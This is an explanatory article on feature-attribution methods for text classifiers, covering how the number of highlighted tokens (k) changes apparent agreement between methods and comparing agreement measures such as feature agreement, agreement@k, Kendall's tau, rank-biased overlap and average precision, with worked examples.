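# Fixed and dynamic choice of k when comparing feature-attribution methods

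## Attribution scores and the number of tokens to count

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed. For a text classifier, which assigns a text a label such as "positive" or "negative", the parts are tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. People rarely look at all the scores. They usually look at a sentence with a few words highlighted, and someone has to choose the number of highlighted words, called k. Researchers who compare two attribution methods usually compare the highlighted words, so k also affects whether the methods seem to agree.

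Practitioners routinely compare attribution methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution tools at work. Almost always, 22 of them run several methods on the same prediction, and participants typically look at the top five to ten features from each. Feature attribution is older than today's language models but is still used to explain them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes per-token scores as the most common kind of highlight explanation and points to recent adaptations for models that generate long answers. It is still easier to study k in classifiers, because there is only one label to explain.

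### From a sentence to a list of scores

An attribution method takes a trained model, an input and the output to be explained, usually the probability or raw score of one label, and returns one number per token. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a formal definition. For a network $F$ and an input $x$ with parts $x_1$ to $x_n$, an attribution is a list of numbers $a_1$ to $a_n$, where $a_i$ measures how much $x_i$ adds to the output compared with a baseline $x'$. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of content. It can be a black picture for images or an embedding of zeros for text, where an embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token.

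An *attribution profile* is the list of scores that one method gives to the tokens of one input, in reading order. The *top-k set* is the k tokens with the highest scores in that profile. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) uses this definition to study how k affects agreement between methods.

Most popular methods for computing $a_i$ are either gradient-based or perturbation-based. Gradient-based methods require access to the inside of the model, whereas perturbation-based methods require only changing the input and measuring the effect on the output.

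### Gradient-based methods

A gradient is a slope: how fast the label's score changes when someone nudges a token's embedding slightly.

*Vanilla Gradient* uses the slope itself. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes it for image pixels with a single backward pass through the network and takes the absolute value, so the scores cannot be negative. For a colour pixel, it keeps the largest of the three channels' absolute values. Text needs a similar step because a token's embedding holds many numbers and each token should have one score.

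*Gradient × Input* multiplies the slope by the input value, and the result can be negative. For a linear model, this is the coefficient times the value, which is what anyone debugging the model would look at. For other models, it is a rough approximation that takes little compute, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

*Integrated Gradient*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance between them:

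$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of $F$ in the direction of $x_i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

A toy function from the same paper shows why averaging the gradient is useful. The output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The input is $x = 2$ and the baseline is $x = 0$. The function is flat at $x = 2$, so Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input both give its only variable a score of zero. Integrated Gradient averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the input, which is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output.

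### Perturbation-based methods

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced *LIME*. The method makes many copies of the input with random words deleted, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

*Partition SHAP* builds on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a version called SHAP, in which features enter the input one at a time and a feature's score is the change in expected output when it enters, averaged over every order of entry. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of tokens, which means 1,024 subsets for a ten-token sentence and over two million for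 21 tokens. According to the documentation of the SHAP software library, Partition SHAP reduces the computation by arranging the features in a hierarchy of groups and working out credit recursively through the groups. With a balanced hierarchy, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of features. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook gives it as the default for text, on the grounds that it makes sense to credit a contiguous chunk of text.

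Shapley values and Integrated Gradient both divide a fixed total among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradient gives all the credit to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole path, while a Shapley calculation gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues reasonably call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

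### Different scales and negative scores

A Vanilla Gradient score is a slope, an Integrated Gradient score is a share of the difference between two outputs, and a SHAP score is a share of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats completeness, which slopes lack, as what gives a score's size and sign their meaning. A LIME score is a regression coefficient, whose units depend on the setup. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, one can fit the linear model to the classifier's probabilities or to its logits (the unbounded raw scores that the classifier converts into probabilities), and the coefficients then describe changes in different quantities. Practitioners seem well aware of these differences. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed,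 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable.

*ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a software library for running several attribution methods on one model, reports scores for the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" These scores are for the positive label, to which the paper's sentiment classifier gave a 92% probability. Integrated Gradient has two rows because the library runs it both with and without multiplication by the input embeddings.

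| Method | Great | movie | for | a | great | nap | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | .35 | .12 | .05 | .06 | .35 | −.00 | .05 |
| LIME | −.07 | −.08 | .03 | −.01 | −.24 | .17 | .06 |
| Vanilla Gradient | .12 | .17 | .06 | .04 | .14 | .23 | .05 |
| Gradient × Input | −.11 | −.09 | −.08 | .03 | .03 | .11 | −.05 |
| Integrated Gradient | −.08 | .10 | .05 | −.06 | .00 | .03 | −.03 |
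| Integrated Gradient × Input | −.09 | −.15 | −.17 | −.15 | −.10 | −.24 | −.10 |

A score of .17 is the highest in the LIME row but the second highest in the Vanilla Gradient row. Every score in the last row is negative.

A negative score means that the token pushed the prediction away from the label. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, where "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. Partition SHAP and LIME therefore contradict each other on "great", which they score .35 and −.24 for the same label.

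The top-k set also depends on how negative scores are handled. Kamp and colleagues select the highest values, Krishna and colleagues select the largest magnitudes, and Attanasio and colleagues discard negative scores before selecting. With k = 1, the top token in the LIME row is "nap" by value and "great" by magnitude, and the last row of the table has no tokens left to select once negative scores are discarded.

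Two methods can conflict in this way without either being at fault. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 1/2, but with a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Both calculations are correct for the same model and prediction, because they measure the change from different starting points.

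### Plausibility and faithfulness

There is no answer key that lists the true contribution of each token, so researchers judge explanations by two other standards.

One of them relies on *human rationales*, the words that annotators marked as important for the correct label. Kamp and colleagues use e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), crowd workers highlighted the important words and then wrote an explanation using them. They highlighted an average of 4 tokens, with a standard deviation of 3, from inputs averaging 21 tokens.

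*Plausibility* here means how well an explanation matches human rationales. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the term more broadly, as how convincing an explanation is to humans. Sun accordingly describes agreement with human highlights as a proxy for plausibility in this broader sense.

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Nobody can observe this directly, so every test of faithfulness is indirect, and Sun considers validating it an open problem. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark that collects datasets with human rationales, measures faithfulness separately from agreement with those rationales.

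An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME traced one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. No annotator would mark those words. If the classifier did depend on them, the explanation was faithful but implausible, and its implausibility made it more useful.

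Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the opposite case, an explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the model reached those answers. They also worry about a more realistic case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning.

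### Two methods and one sentence

The following example and its scores are invented. A classifier has labelled the sentence "The man in a suit is reading a paper." and two attribution methods, A and B, have scored its ten tokens.

| Token | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| The | .02 | .05 |
| man | .30 | .28 |
| in | .05 | .20 |
| a (first) | .04 | .02 |
| suit | .22 | .25 |
| is | .03 | .09 |
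| reading | .60 | .18 |
| a (second) | .40 | .24 |
| paper | .45 | .09 |
| full stop | −.01 | .10 |

Each column is an attribution profile. The scales differ, as they do with real methods. A score of .25 ranks "suit" second in B but would rank only fifth in A. The single negative score ranks last in A by both value and magnitude, so the choice between those two rules makes no difference here, although the choice of k does.

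| k | Top-k set of A | Top-k set of B | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reading | man | none |
| 2 | reading, paper | man, suit | none |
| 3 | reading, paper, second "a" | man, suit, second "a" | second "a" |
| 4 | reading, paper, second "a", man | man, suit, second "a", in | second "a", man |

Someone who highlights one or two tokens would report that the methods disagree completely. A seems to explain the label by what the man is doing, and B by who he is. At k = 3 they share one token, an article. At k = 4 they share two of four, which many people would call moderate agreement. At k = 5, "suit" joins A's set and "reading" joins B's, so they share four of five. The model and both methods' scores are the same for every k.

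A claim that A and B agree or disagree is therefore incomplete unless it states k. Ribeiro and colleagues had to choose k in 2016 because LIME needs a limit on the number of words it shows. They suggested that the limit could be as large as the user can handle or could vary between inputs, but they used a constant and left the alternatives to future work. When Attanasio and colleagues measure plausibility, they set k to the average length of the human rationales in a dataset, which works only if the dataset has such annotations. Kamp and colleagues set k by counting the peaks in the attribution profile, so A and B can have different values of k even on the same sentence.

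## Measuring how far two explanations agree

Two explanations can differ in their top tokens, the order of those tokens, the signs of their scores or the scores themselves. A measure of agreement has to count some of these differences and leave out others. Krishna and colleagues based their measures on half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists, who worked for technology and financial companies in the United States. Twenty-one of them (84%) had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction.

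Twenty-one participants called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information" they rely on, and considered two explanations to disagree if their top features differed. Eighteen also compared the order of the top features, and 19 compared the signs. One participant had seen bankruptcy count towards the denial of a loan in one explanation and against it in another. Sixteen checked the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. Hardly anyone wanted to compare the raw scores, which are on different scales.

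### Four measures for top-k sets

Krishna and colleagues turned the first three concerns into four measures. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the top-k sets of methods A and B for one input. Let $r_A(w)$ be the rank of token $w$ according to A, with 1 for the highest, and $s_A(w)$ the sign of its score.

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{w \in S_A \cap S_B : r_A(w) = r_B(w)\}|}{k}$$

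$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{w \in S_A \cap S_B : s_A(w) = s_B(w)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{signed rank agreement} = \frac{|\{w \in S_A \cap S_B : r_A(w) = r_B(w),\ s_A(w) = s_B(w)\}|}{k}$$

All four measures range from 0 to 1. The last three can never exceed feature agreement, because each counts only the shared tokens that meet an additional condition.

In the invented example about the man reading a paper, the only features in both methods' top four (k = 4) are "man" and the second "a", so feature agreement is .50. Both methods rank the second "a" third, but "man" is fourth in A and first in B, so rank agreement is .25. All the scores involved are positive, so sign agreement is also .50 and signed rank agreement is also .25.

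Sign affects agreement in the scores that Attanasio and colleagues report for "Great movie for a great nap!" With k = 2 and selection by magnitude, Partition SHAP picks both occurrences of "great", while LIME picks the second "great" and "nap". Feature agreement is .50 because the methods share one of their two tokens, but sign agreement is zero because they give the second "great" opposite signs. Someone who looked only at which words were highlighted would miss this contradiction.

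Rank agreement is a very strict measure. Suppose one method ranks its top four tokens w, x, y, z and another ranks them v, w, x, y. They share three tokens and put them in the same order, but v moves each of the others down one place, so rank agreement is zero. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, give a real case of this kind. They compared LIME's explanations of a patient's description of symptoms before and after changing two words, "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" came first both times, but "choking" moved from fourth to second and "eat" from second to fourth. The Jaccard overlap of the two lists, meaning the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words, was .72. A measure based on whether each position held the same word came to .10. (They call this measure Kendall's tau, but their formula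 counts mismatched positions.)

Feature agreement and rank agreement can also move in opposite directions as k grows. In the invented example, feature agreement rises from .33 at k = 3 to .80 at k = 5, while rank agreement falls from .33 to .20. Krishna and colleagues also found that rank agreement fell as k grew for a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants with seven features. So the claim that methods agree less at larger k may be true of the order of the features but not of which features the methods select.

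On news sentences, with k = 11, rank agreement was below .1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement for the same explanations reached .61, between Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input. Krishna and colleagues describe the disagreement on this dataset as severe, which is fair for the positions of words but overstates how much the methods differ in the words they select.

### Agreement@k

Feature agreement assumes that both sets contain k tokens. If a selection rule takes four tokens from A and three from B, it is not clear whether to divide the number of shared tokens by four or by three. Kamp and colleagues therefore introduced *agreement@k*, which works for sets of different sizes and for more than two methods.

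The first step is to calculate the relevance of each token, which is the share of the $m$ methods that select it:

$$r(w) = \frac{\text{number of methods that select } w}{m}$$

The score of a sentence is the average relevance of the tokens that at least one method selects:

$$\text{agreement@}k(s) = \frac{\sum_{w} r(w)}{\text{number of tokens with } r(w) > 0}$$

The score of a dataset is the mean of its sentence scores.

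At k = 4 in the invented example, six tokens appear in at least one set. "Man" and the second "a" have a relevance of 1, and "reading", "paper", "suit" and "in" have a relevance of ½. The relevances add up to 4, so agreement@k is 4/6, or .67.

Kamp and colleagues exclude the tokens that no method selects because agreement on irrelevant tokens would inflate the score. The sentence has four such tokens. If they counted as agreement, the methods would agree on six of the ten tokens, for a score of .60. If the sentence had 50 tokens and the sets stayed the same, that score would be .92, only because there would be more tokens that neither method selects.

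For two methods, agreement@k is a rescaled Jaccard overlap. Let $I$ be the number of tokens in both sets and $U$ the number in at least one. The $I$ shared tokens each have a relevance of 1, and the other $U - I$ tokens each have a relevance of ½. Therefore

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{I + \tfrac{1}{2}(U - I)}{U} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{I}{U}\right) = \frac{1 + \text{Jaccard overlap}}{2}$$

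The Jaccard overlap at k = 4 is 2/6, or .33, and (1 + .33)/2 gives .67 again.

Agreement@k for two methods runs from .5 to 1. Two methods with no selected token in common score .5, which a reader expecting a scale from 0 to 1 could easily mistake for moderate agreement. Differences also look smaller than on the Jaccard scale, because a gain of .05 in agreement@k is a gain of .10 in Jaccard overlap. With six methods the minimum is 1/6, since a token that only one method selects has a relevance of 1/6. Scores for different numbers of methods are therefore not comparable.

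The two sets no longer need to be the same size. If a rule selects method A's top four tokens and method B's top three, and the sets share two of five distinct tokens, the Jaccard overlap is .40 and agreement@k is .70.

When both sets have k tokens, feature agreement and Jaccard overlap give the same information about a single sentence. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026), a study of unstable predictions in knowledge graphs, points out that a feature agreement of $f$ corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of $f/(2-f)$. Agreement@k is therefore $1/(2-f)$. The table gives all four measures for the invented example.

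| k | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Jaccard overlap | Agreement@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .00 | .00 | .00 | .50 |
| 2 | .00 | .00 | .00 | .50 |
| 3 | .33 | .33 | .20 | .60 |
| 4 | .50 | .25 | .33 | .67 |
| 5 | .80 | .20 | .67 | .83 |

Two pairs of methods with the same average feature agreement over a dataset can differ in average agreement@k, because the relation between the two measures is not linear. Take two pairs of methods, two sentences and k = 4. The first pair shares two tokens in each sentence. The second pair shares all four tokens in one sentence and none in the other. Average feature agreement is .50 for both pairs, but average agreement@k is .67 for the first and .75 for the second. Agreement@k favors pairs whose overlap is uneven across sentences, so two papers using different measures could rank the same pairs differently without either making a mistake.

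None of these measures depends on how close the scores are. In B, "suit" has .25 and the second "a" has .24, so a tiny change would swap their ranks. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such small changes. They reran SHAP on the same model and input with different random samples of the background data that SHAP uses to fill in absent features, and compared the results with reference values from randomly generated explanations. On a credit dataset with ten features, the ordinary geometric distance between two lists of scores almost never exceeded its reference value. The difference between the top-3 sets exceeded its reference value in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method.

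Near-ties around third place could account for much of this, since small changes in close scores can change which features are in the top three. They can't account for all of it, because for one neural network the top feature itself differed in 43% of comparisons. Still, a low overlap between two methods is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent each method's own results are.

### Correlating whole rankings

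Rank correlation avoids the choice of k by comparing the order of all the tokens. Spearman's $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient calculated on ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ is based on pairs of tokens. A pair is concordant if both methods put the same token first and discordant if they put different tokens first. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ tokens,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

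Kendall's $\tau$ and Spearman's $\rho$ both range from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones. The ten tokens in the invented example form 45 pairs. Of these, 28 are concordant, 16 are discordant and one is tied in B ("is" and "paper" both have .09), so $\tau$ is about .27. Spearman's $\rho$ is about .43.

Krishna and colleagues use Spearman's coefficient as their fifth measure. Their sixth, *pairwise rank agreement*, is the share of feature pairs that two methods put in the same order. They designed both for a set of features that the user chooses, such as salary and credit score. A sentence has no obvious equivalent of such a set, and in their text experiments they used every token.

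Pairwise rank agreement can make two rankings seem more similar than they are. If there are no ties, it equals $(1 + \tau)/2$, so a value of .5 means no correlation. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to make attribution methods agree, and used this measure to evaluate the results on housing data. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, rose from 56% to 79%, which is equivalent to $\tau$ rising from .12 to .58. The improvement is large, but the initial 56% describes two nearly unrelated rankings.

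Schwarzschild and colleagues also show that correlating scores and correlating ranks can lead to opposite conclusions. In one pair of profiles, Spearman's coefficient is 1.00 but the ordinary correlation of the raw scores is −.83. They rank features by magnitude, so a feature can keep its rank when its sign changes. In another pair, the raw scores are almost perfectly correlated but the ranks differ a lot.

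For text, the main problem with rank correlation is that unimportant tokens count as much as important ones. Four tokens in the invented example are in neither method's top four: "The", the first "a", "is" and the full stop. A's scores for them lie between −.01 and .04, so we can learn almost nothing about the prediction from their order. Yet they account for five of the 16 discordant pairs. Rearranging B's small scores for these tokens to match A's order would raise $\tau$ from .27 to .49 without changing any top-k set up to k = 5.

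*MCIR* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for correlated features, notes that high top-k agreement can coexist with low agreement on the whole ranking for this reason. The reverse can also happen. Suppose A and B rank the 50 tokens of a sentence in the same order, except that A's first three tokens are fourth, fifth and sixth in B, and A's fourth, fifth and sixth are B's first three. Only nine of the 1,225 pairs are discordant, so $\tau$ is .99. At k = 3, however, the methods have no token in common, so a user shown only the top three tokens would see two completely different explanations.

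### The case against rank correlation

Researchers began using Kendall's $\tau$ during a debate about attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each token when it combines information from several. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one token at a time. The correlations were mostly weak, and Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights do not explain predictions. How often a correlation was statistically significant depended largely on input length. Significance is a poor guide to how much two methods agree, because a long document has enough tokens to make even a weak correlation significant.

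Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, asked whether established attribution methods would pass the same test. They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares a network's internal activations with those for a reference input) and two fast approximations of SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. They used two datasets of film reviews and three of sentence pairs. For each dataset, they trained three copies each of DistilBERT, a small transformer, and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text token by token in both directions. They then explained 500 test inputs per copy.

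The methods hardly agreed when explaining DistilBERT. The average $\tau$ between LIME and Integrated Gradients was between .10 and .29, depending on the dataset. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, correlated at only .04 to .18. Methods that share most of their calculation, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, correlated more strongly, at .39 to .55. On the BiLSTM, correlations were much higher for film reviews, at .65 between LIME and Integrated Gradients on the longer reviews and .87 between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on single sentences. They were lower for sentence pairs.

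Neely and colleagues draw three objections from this. First, if established methods do not correlate with each other, it makes little sense to require a new method to correlate with them. Second, similar explanations can have uncorrelated rankings. Third, there may be no single ideal ranking, because several different rankings may each describe part of what the model does.

Their example for the second objection is the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial". Heatmaps from the different methods look alike at first glance, and almost all of them highlight "technically", but the average $\tau$ across the methods is .01. This objection counts most against rank correlation, because it concerns tokens that nobody would look at. The other two apply just as well to feature agreement or any other comparison between methods, since if there is no ideal ranking,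 there is no ideal top-k set either.

Noise among unimportant tokens probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement on DistilBERT. Long film reviews have plenty of unimportant tokens, and LIME and Integrated Gradients still reached a $\tau$ of .65 on them with the BiLSTM, so rank correlation can be high for text when methods agree. An average $\tau$ can't show how much of the genuine disagreement on DistilBERT concerns the top tokens.

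Jain and Wallace suggested that comparing only the top k tokens would reduce noise and come closer to what users care about. Neely and colleagues reply that a systematic way to calculate k for different models, tasks and datasets is hard to find. That is a fair reply, but it is more a reason to work on how to choose k than to give up on top-k sets.

### Averaging over every k

Another option is to calculate agreement for every possible k and plot the results as a curve. Kamp and colleagues do this with agreement@k for each pair of methods. Partition SHAP and LIME have the highest agreement of any pair, especially at small k, while agreement between most other pairs rises as k grows. Measuring at a single k would show the size of the gap between that pair and the others at one point, but not that the gap narrows.

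A single number is easier to report than a curve, so some researchers average the curve. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), a study of how stable feature rankings are, uses *average overlap* alongside Jaccard overlap and a top-k version of Kendall's $\tau$. Average overlap is the mean of feature agreement at k = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a maximum depth. The top of the ranking has more influence because a token that both methods rank first counts at every depth, while one that they first share at k = 5 counts only from that depth on. The result depends heavily on the maximum depth. In the invented example, average overlap is .33 up to depth 5 and .60 over all ten tokens.

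*Rank-biased overlap* replaces the maximum depth with weights that shrink steadily. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, developed it to compare lists such as search results, which may be incomplete and have only some items in common. Let $A_d$ be the feature agreement at depth $d$. Then

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The parameter $p$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the probability that an imaginary reader who starts at the first item goes on from each item to the next. The reader looks at $1/(1-p)$ items on average, or two for $p = .5$ and ten for $p = .9$. With $p = .5$, the first depth has half of the total weight, the second a quarter and the third an eighth.

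So $p$ largely replaces k in setting how much the lower ranks count. The next table gives rank-biased overlap for the invented example, with the usual assumption that agreement stays at its final value beyond the end of the lists.

| p | Average number of tokens read | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|
| .5 | 2 | .12 |
| .7 | 3.3 | .31 |
| .9 | 10 | .67 |

Depending on the value of $p$, a researcher could report near-total disagreement or fairly good agreement between the same two profiles. The choice of $p$ matters here because A and B have different top tokens but agree further down. It matters much less when the top token is the same. In Burger and colleagues' symptom example, where "heartburn" came first in both lists, rank-biased overlap was .75, .69 and .74 for the same three values of $p$.

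Unlike two lists of search results, two attribution rankings of a sentence always contain the same tokens, so they agree completely once every token is included. With ten tokens and $p = .9$, the depths beyond the tenth token carry .35 of the total weight, which is more than half of the score of .67. Any two rankings of those tokens would get the same .35, even if one were the reverse of the other.

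Hwang and colleagues set $p = 1 - 1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features. This adapts the measure to the size of the input, but for inputs of almost any length, about a third of the score then comes from positions beyond the end of the list. They compare their results with random rankings, so this does not mislead them. Reporting the raw score without such a comparison would make the methods look too similar.

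*A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that handles the end of the list differently, by reporting a lower score and an upper bound. The lower score counts only items in the lists, while the upper bound is the score if further matching items follow. For the invented example with $p = .9$, these are .53 and .67. The lower score is odd for sentences, since two identical rankings of ten tokens would score only .86.

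Comparing rankings also requires a rule for ties. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that breaking ties by a fixed criterion, such as a document's identification number, inflates the score because tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. Breaking ties between tokens by their position in the sentence would have the same effect. In their simulated rankings, the choice between a fixed criterion and random tie-breaking changed the score enough to show at two decimal places in 66% of cases. One of their solutions is to average the score over all possible orders of the tied items. Exact ties are rare among gradients, but they can be common when researchers round scores or compare a method with a few human annotators.

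Some studies cut the lists to the top k features before calculating rank-biased overlap, so both $p$ and k affect the result. *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (2020) compares two methods for explaining models made of decision trees. The median overlap was .61 for the top three features, .65 for the top five and .77 for all features.

No single measure has become standard. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares methods that score training examples instead of tokens, reports Spearman's $\rho$, Kendall's $\tau$ and rank-biased overlap together. Reporting all three seems sensible for tokens too. If $\tau$ is low but rank-biased overlap with a small $p$ is high, the two explanations disagree mostly about low-ranked tokens, which few people would look at.

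### Comparing a ranking with human rationales

Annotators usually mark words without ranking them, so rank correlation is of little use for comparing a method's attributions with human annotations. Neely and colleagues could not use one benchmark of human annotations because the annotations did not cover every token and so gave no ranking. Moffat and colleagues treat comparing a ranking with a set as a separate problem, and list *average precision* among the measures for it. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) used average precision to compare attribution methods with human rationales.

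To calculate it, one goes down the method's ranking and stops at every token that the annotators marked. At each stop, one works out the precision, which is the share of tokens so far that the annotators marked. Average precision is the mean of these values. If $H$ is the human rationale and $r(w)$ is the method's rank for token $w$,

$$\text{average precision} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{w \in H} \frac{|\{v \in H : r(v) \le r(w)\}|}{r(w)}$$

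Suppose that annotators marked "man", "reading" and "paper" in the invented example. A ranks "reading" first, "paper" second and "man" fourth, so the precisions at those ranks are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and its average precision is .92. B ranks "man" first and "reading" fifth, and "paper" ties with "is" for seventh. Its average precision is .61 if "paper" is placed seventh and .59 if it is placed eighth. The mean of a method's average precision over all sentences in a dataset is its *mean average precision*.

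The area under the precision-recall curve is a closely related measure. Recall is the share of the marked tokens that the method selects. As k goes from 1 to the length of the sentence, precision and recall trace a curve, and average precision is a common way to calculate the area under it. A high value means that the method ranks marked tokens above unmarked ones, however many tokens someone later highlights.

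Average precision does not depend on the order of the unmarked tokens below the last marked one, so it avoids part of the problem with rank correlation. It also does not depend on the order of the marked tokens among themselves, which can hide a difference that matters to users. For example, a method that ranks "reading" first and one that ranks "man" first could get the same score. Even a random ranking scores higher when annotators mark more of the sentence. Since the reference is what people marked, a high score is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

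Annotators rarely mark exactly the same words, so Kamp and colleagues score each token by the share of their three annotators who marked it, which can only be 0, .33, .67 or 1. The scores give a rough human ranking that they can compare with attribution methods using agreement@k. With so few annotators, many tokens tie, and the researchers break ties at random, so chance can decide which tokens count as the human top k.

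Average precision needs no cut-off when it is calculated over the whole ranking. Some researchers calculate it only over the top k ranks, because those are the ones people see. Kamp and colleagues point out that this leaves open how to choose k.

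## Using the same k for every input

Most studies choose one k and apply it to every input. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, note that k is usually between 1 and 10 and that researchers often pay little attention to how they choose it. The studies give quite different reasons for their choice of k, and some give none.

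### How studies have chosen k

The best-justified choice of a fixed k is in an experiment where the researchers decided which words would matter. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens that determined the label in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, a single token decided the label. In another, two tokens decided it only if both were present, and in the third, the order of two tokens decided it. Classifiers trained on a mixture of planted and ordinary examples got at least 99.7% of the planted test examples right, while those trained only on ordinary examples got 50%, the same as guessing. The planted tokens were therefore the ones the model used, so Bastings and colleagues set k to 1 for the single token and 2 for the pairs.

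Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, had no such answer key. They studied how BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, answers questions about a passage, using Integrated Gradient to find the words that matter at each of its 12 layers. They looked at the top five words, in passages of 100 to 300 words in one dataset and about 500 in the other. They argue for looking only at the top of the ranking because the layers differed a lot when compared on their two highest-scoring words alone, but looked much more alike once those two words were removed. This is a good argument for a small k, but not for five in particular, since the test used two.

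In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) showed three professional fraud analysts the top six of 111 features for each payment. The researchers presented the explanations as a short list of features and contributions because it is simple and readable, but they give no reason for showing six. Krishna and colleagues used k = 11 for news sentences because 11 is a quarter of the average sentence length, but they do not explain why they chose a quarter. They used k = 5 for the seven features of COMPAS.

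Setting k to the average length of the human rationales at least bases it on something independent of the attribution methods. Kamp and colleagues do this in their 2024 paper, using k = 4 for e-SNLI. But the standard deviation is 3, which is large for an average of 4. Annotators often marked as few as one word or as many as seven, so the average is a poor estimate of the rationale length for any particular sentence pair.

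Setting k to a percentage of each input's length is a compromise between using one number for all inputs and estimating k separately for each. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) selected the top 10% of tokens when measuring how much explanations help a "student" model learn to imitate a "teacher" model that classifies film reviews. They state that they chose a fixed percentage for comparability, since each attribution method then gives the student the same amount of information about a review. Kamp and colleagues (2024) attribute a different reason to them, that longer inputs contain a greater number of important tokens.

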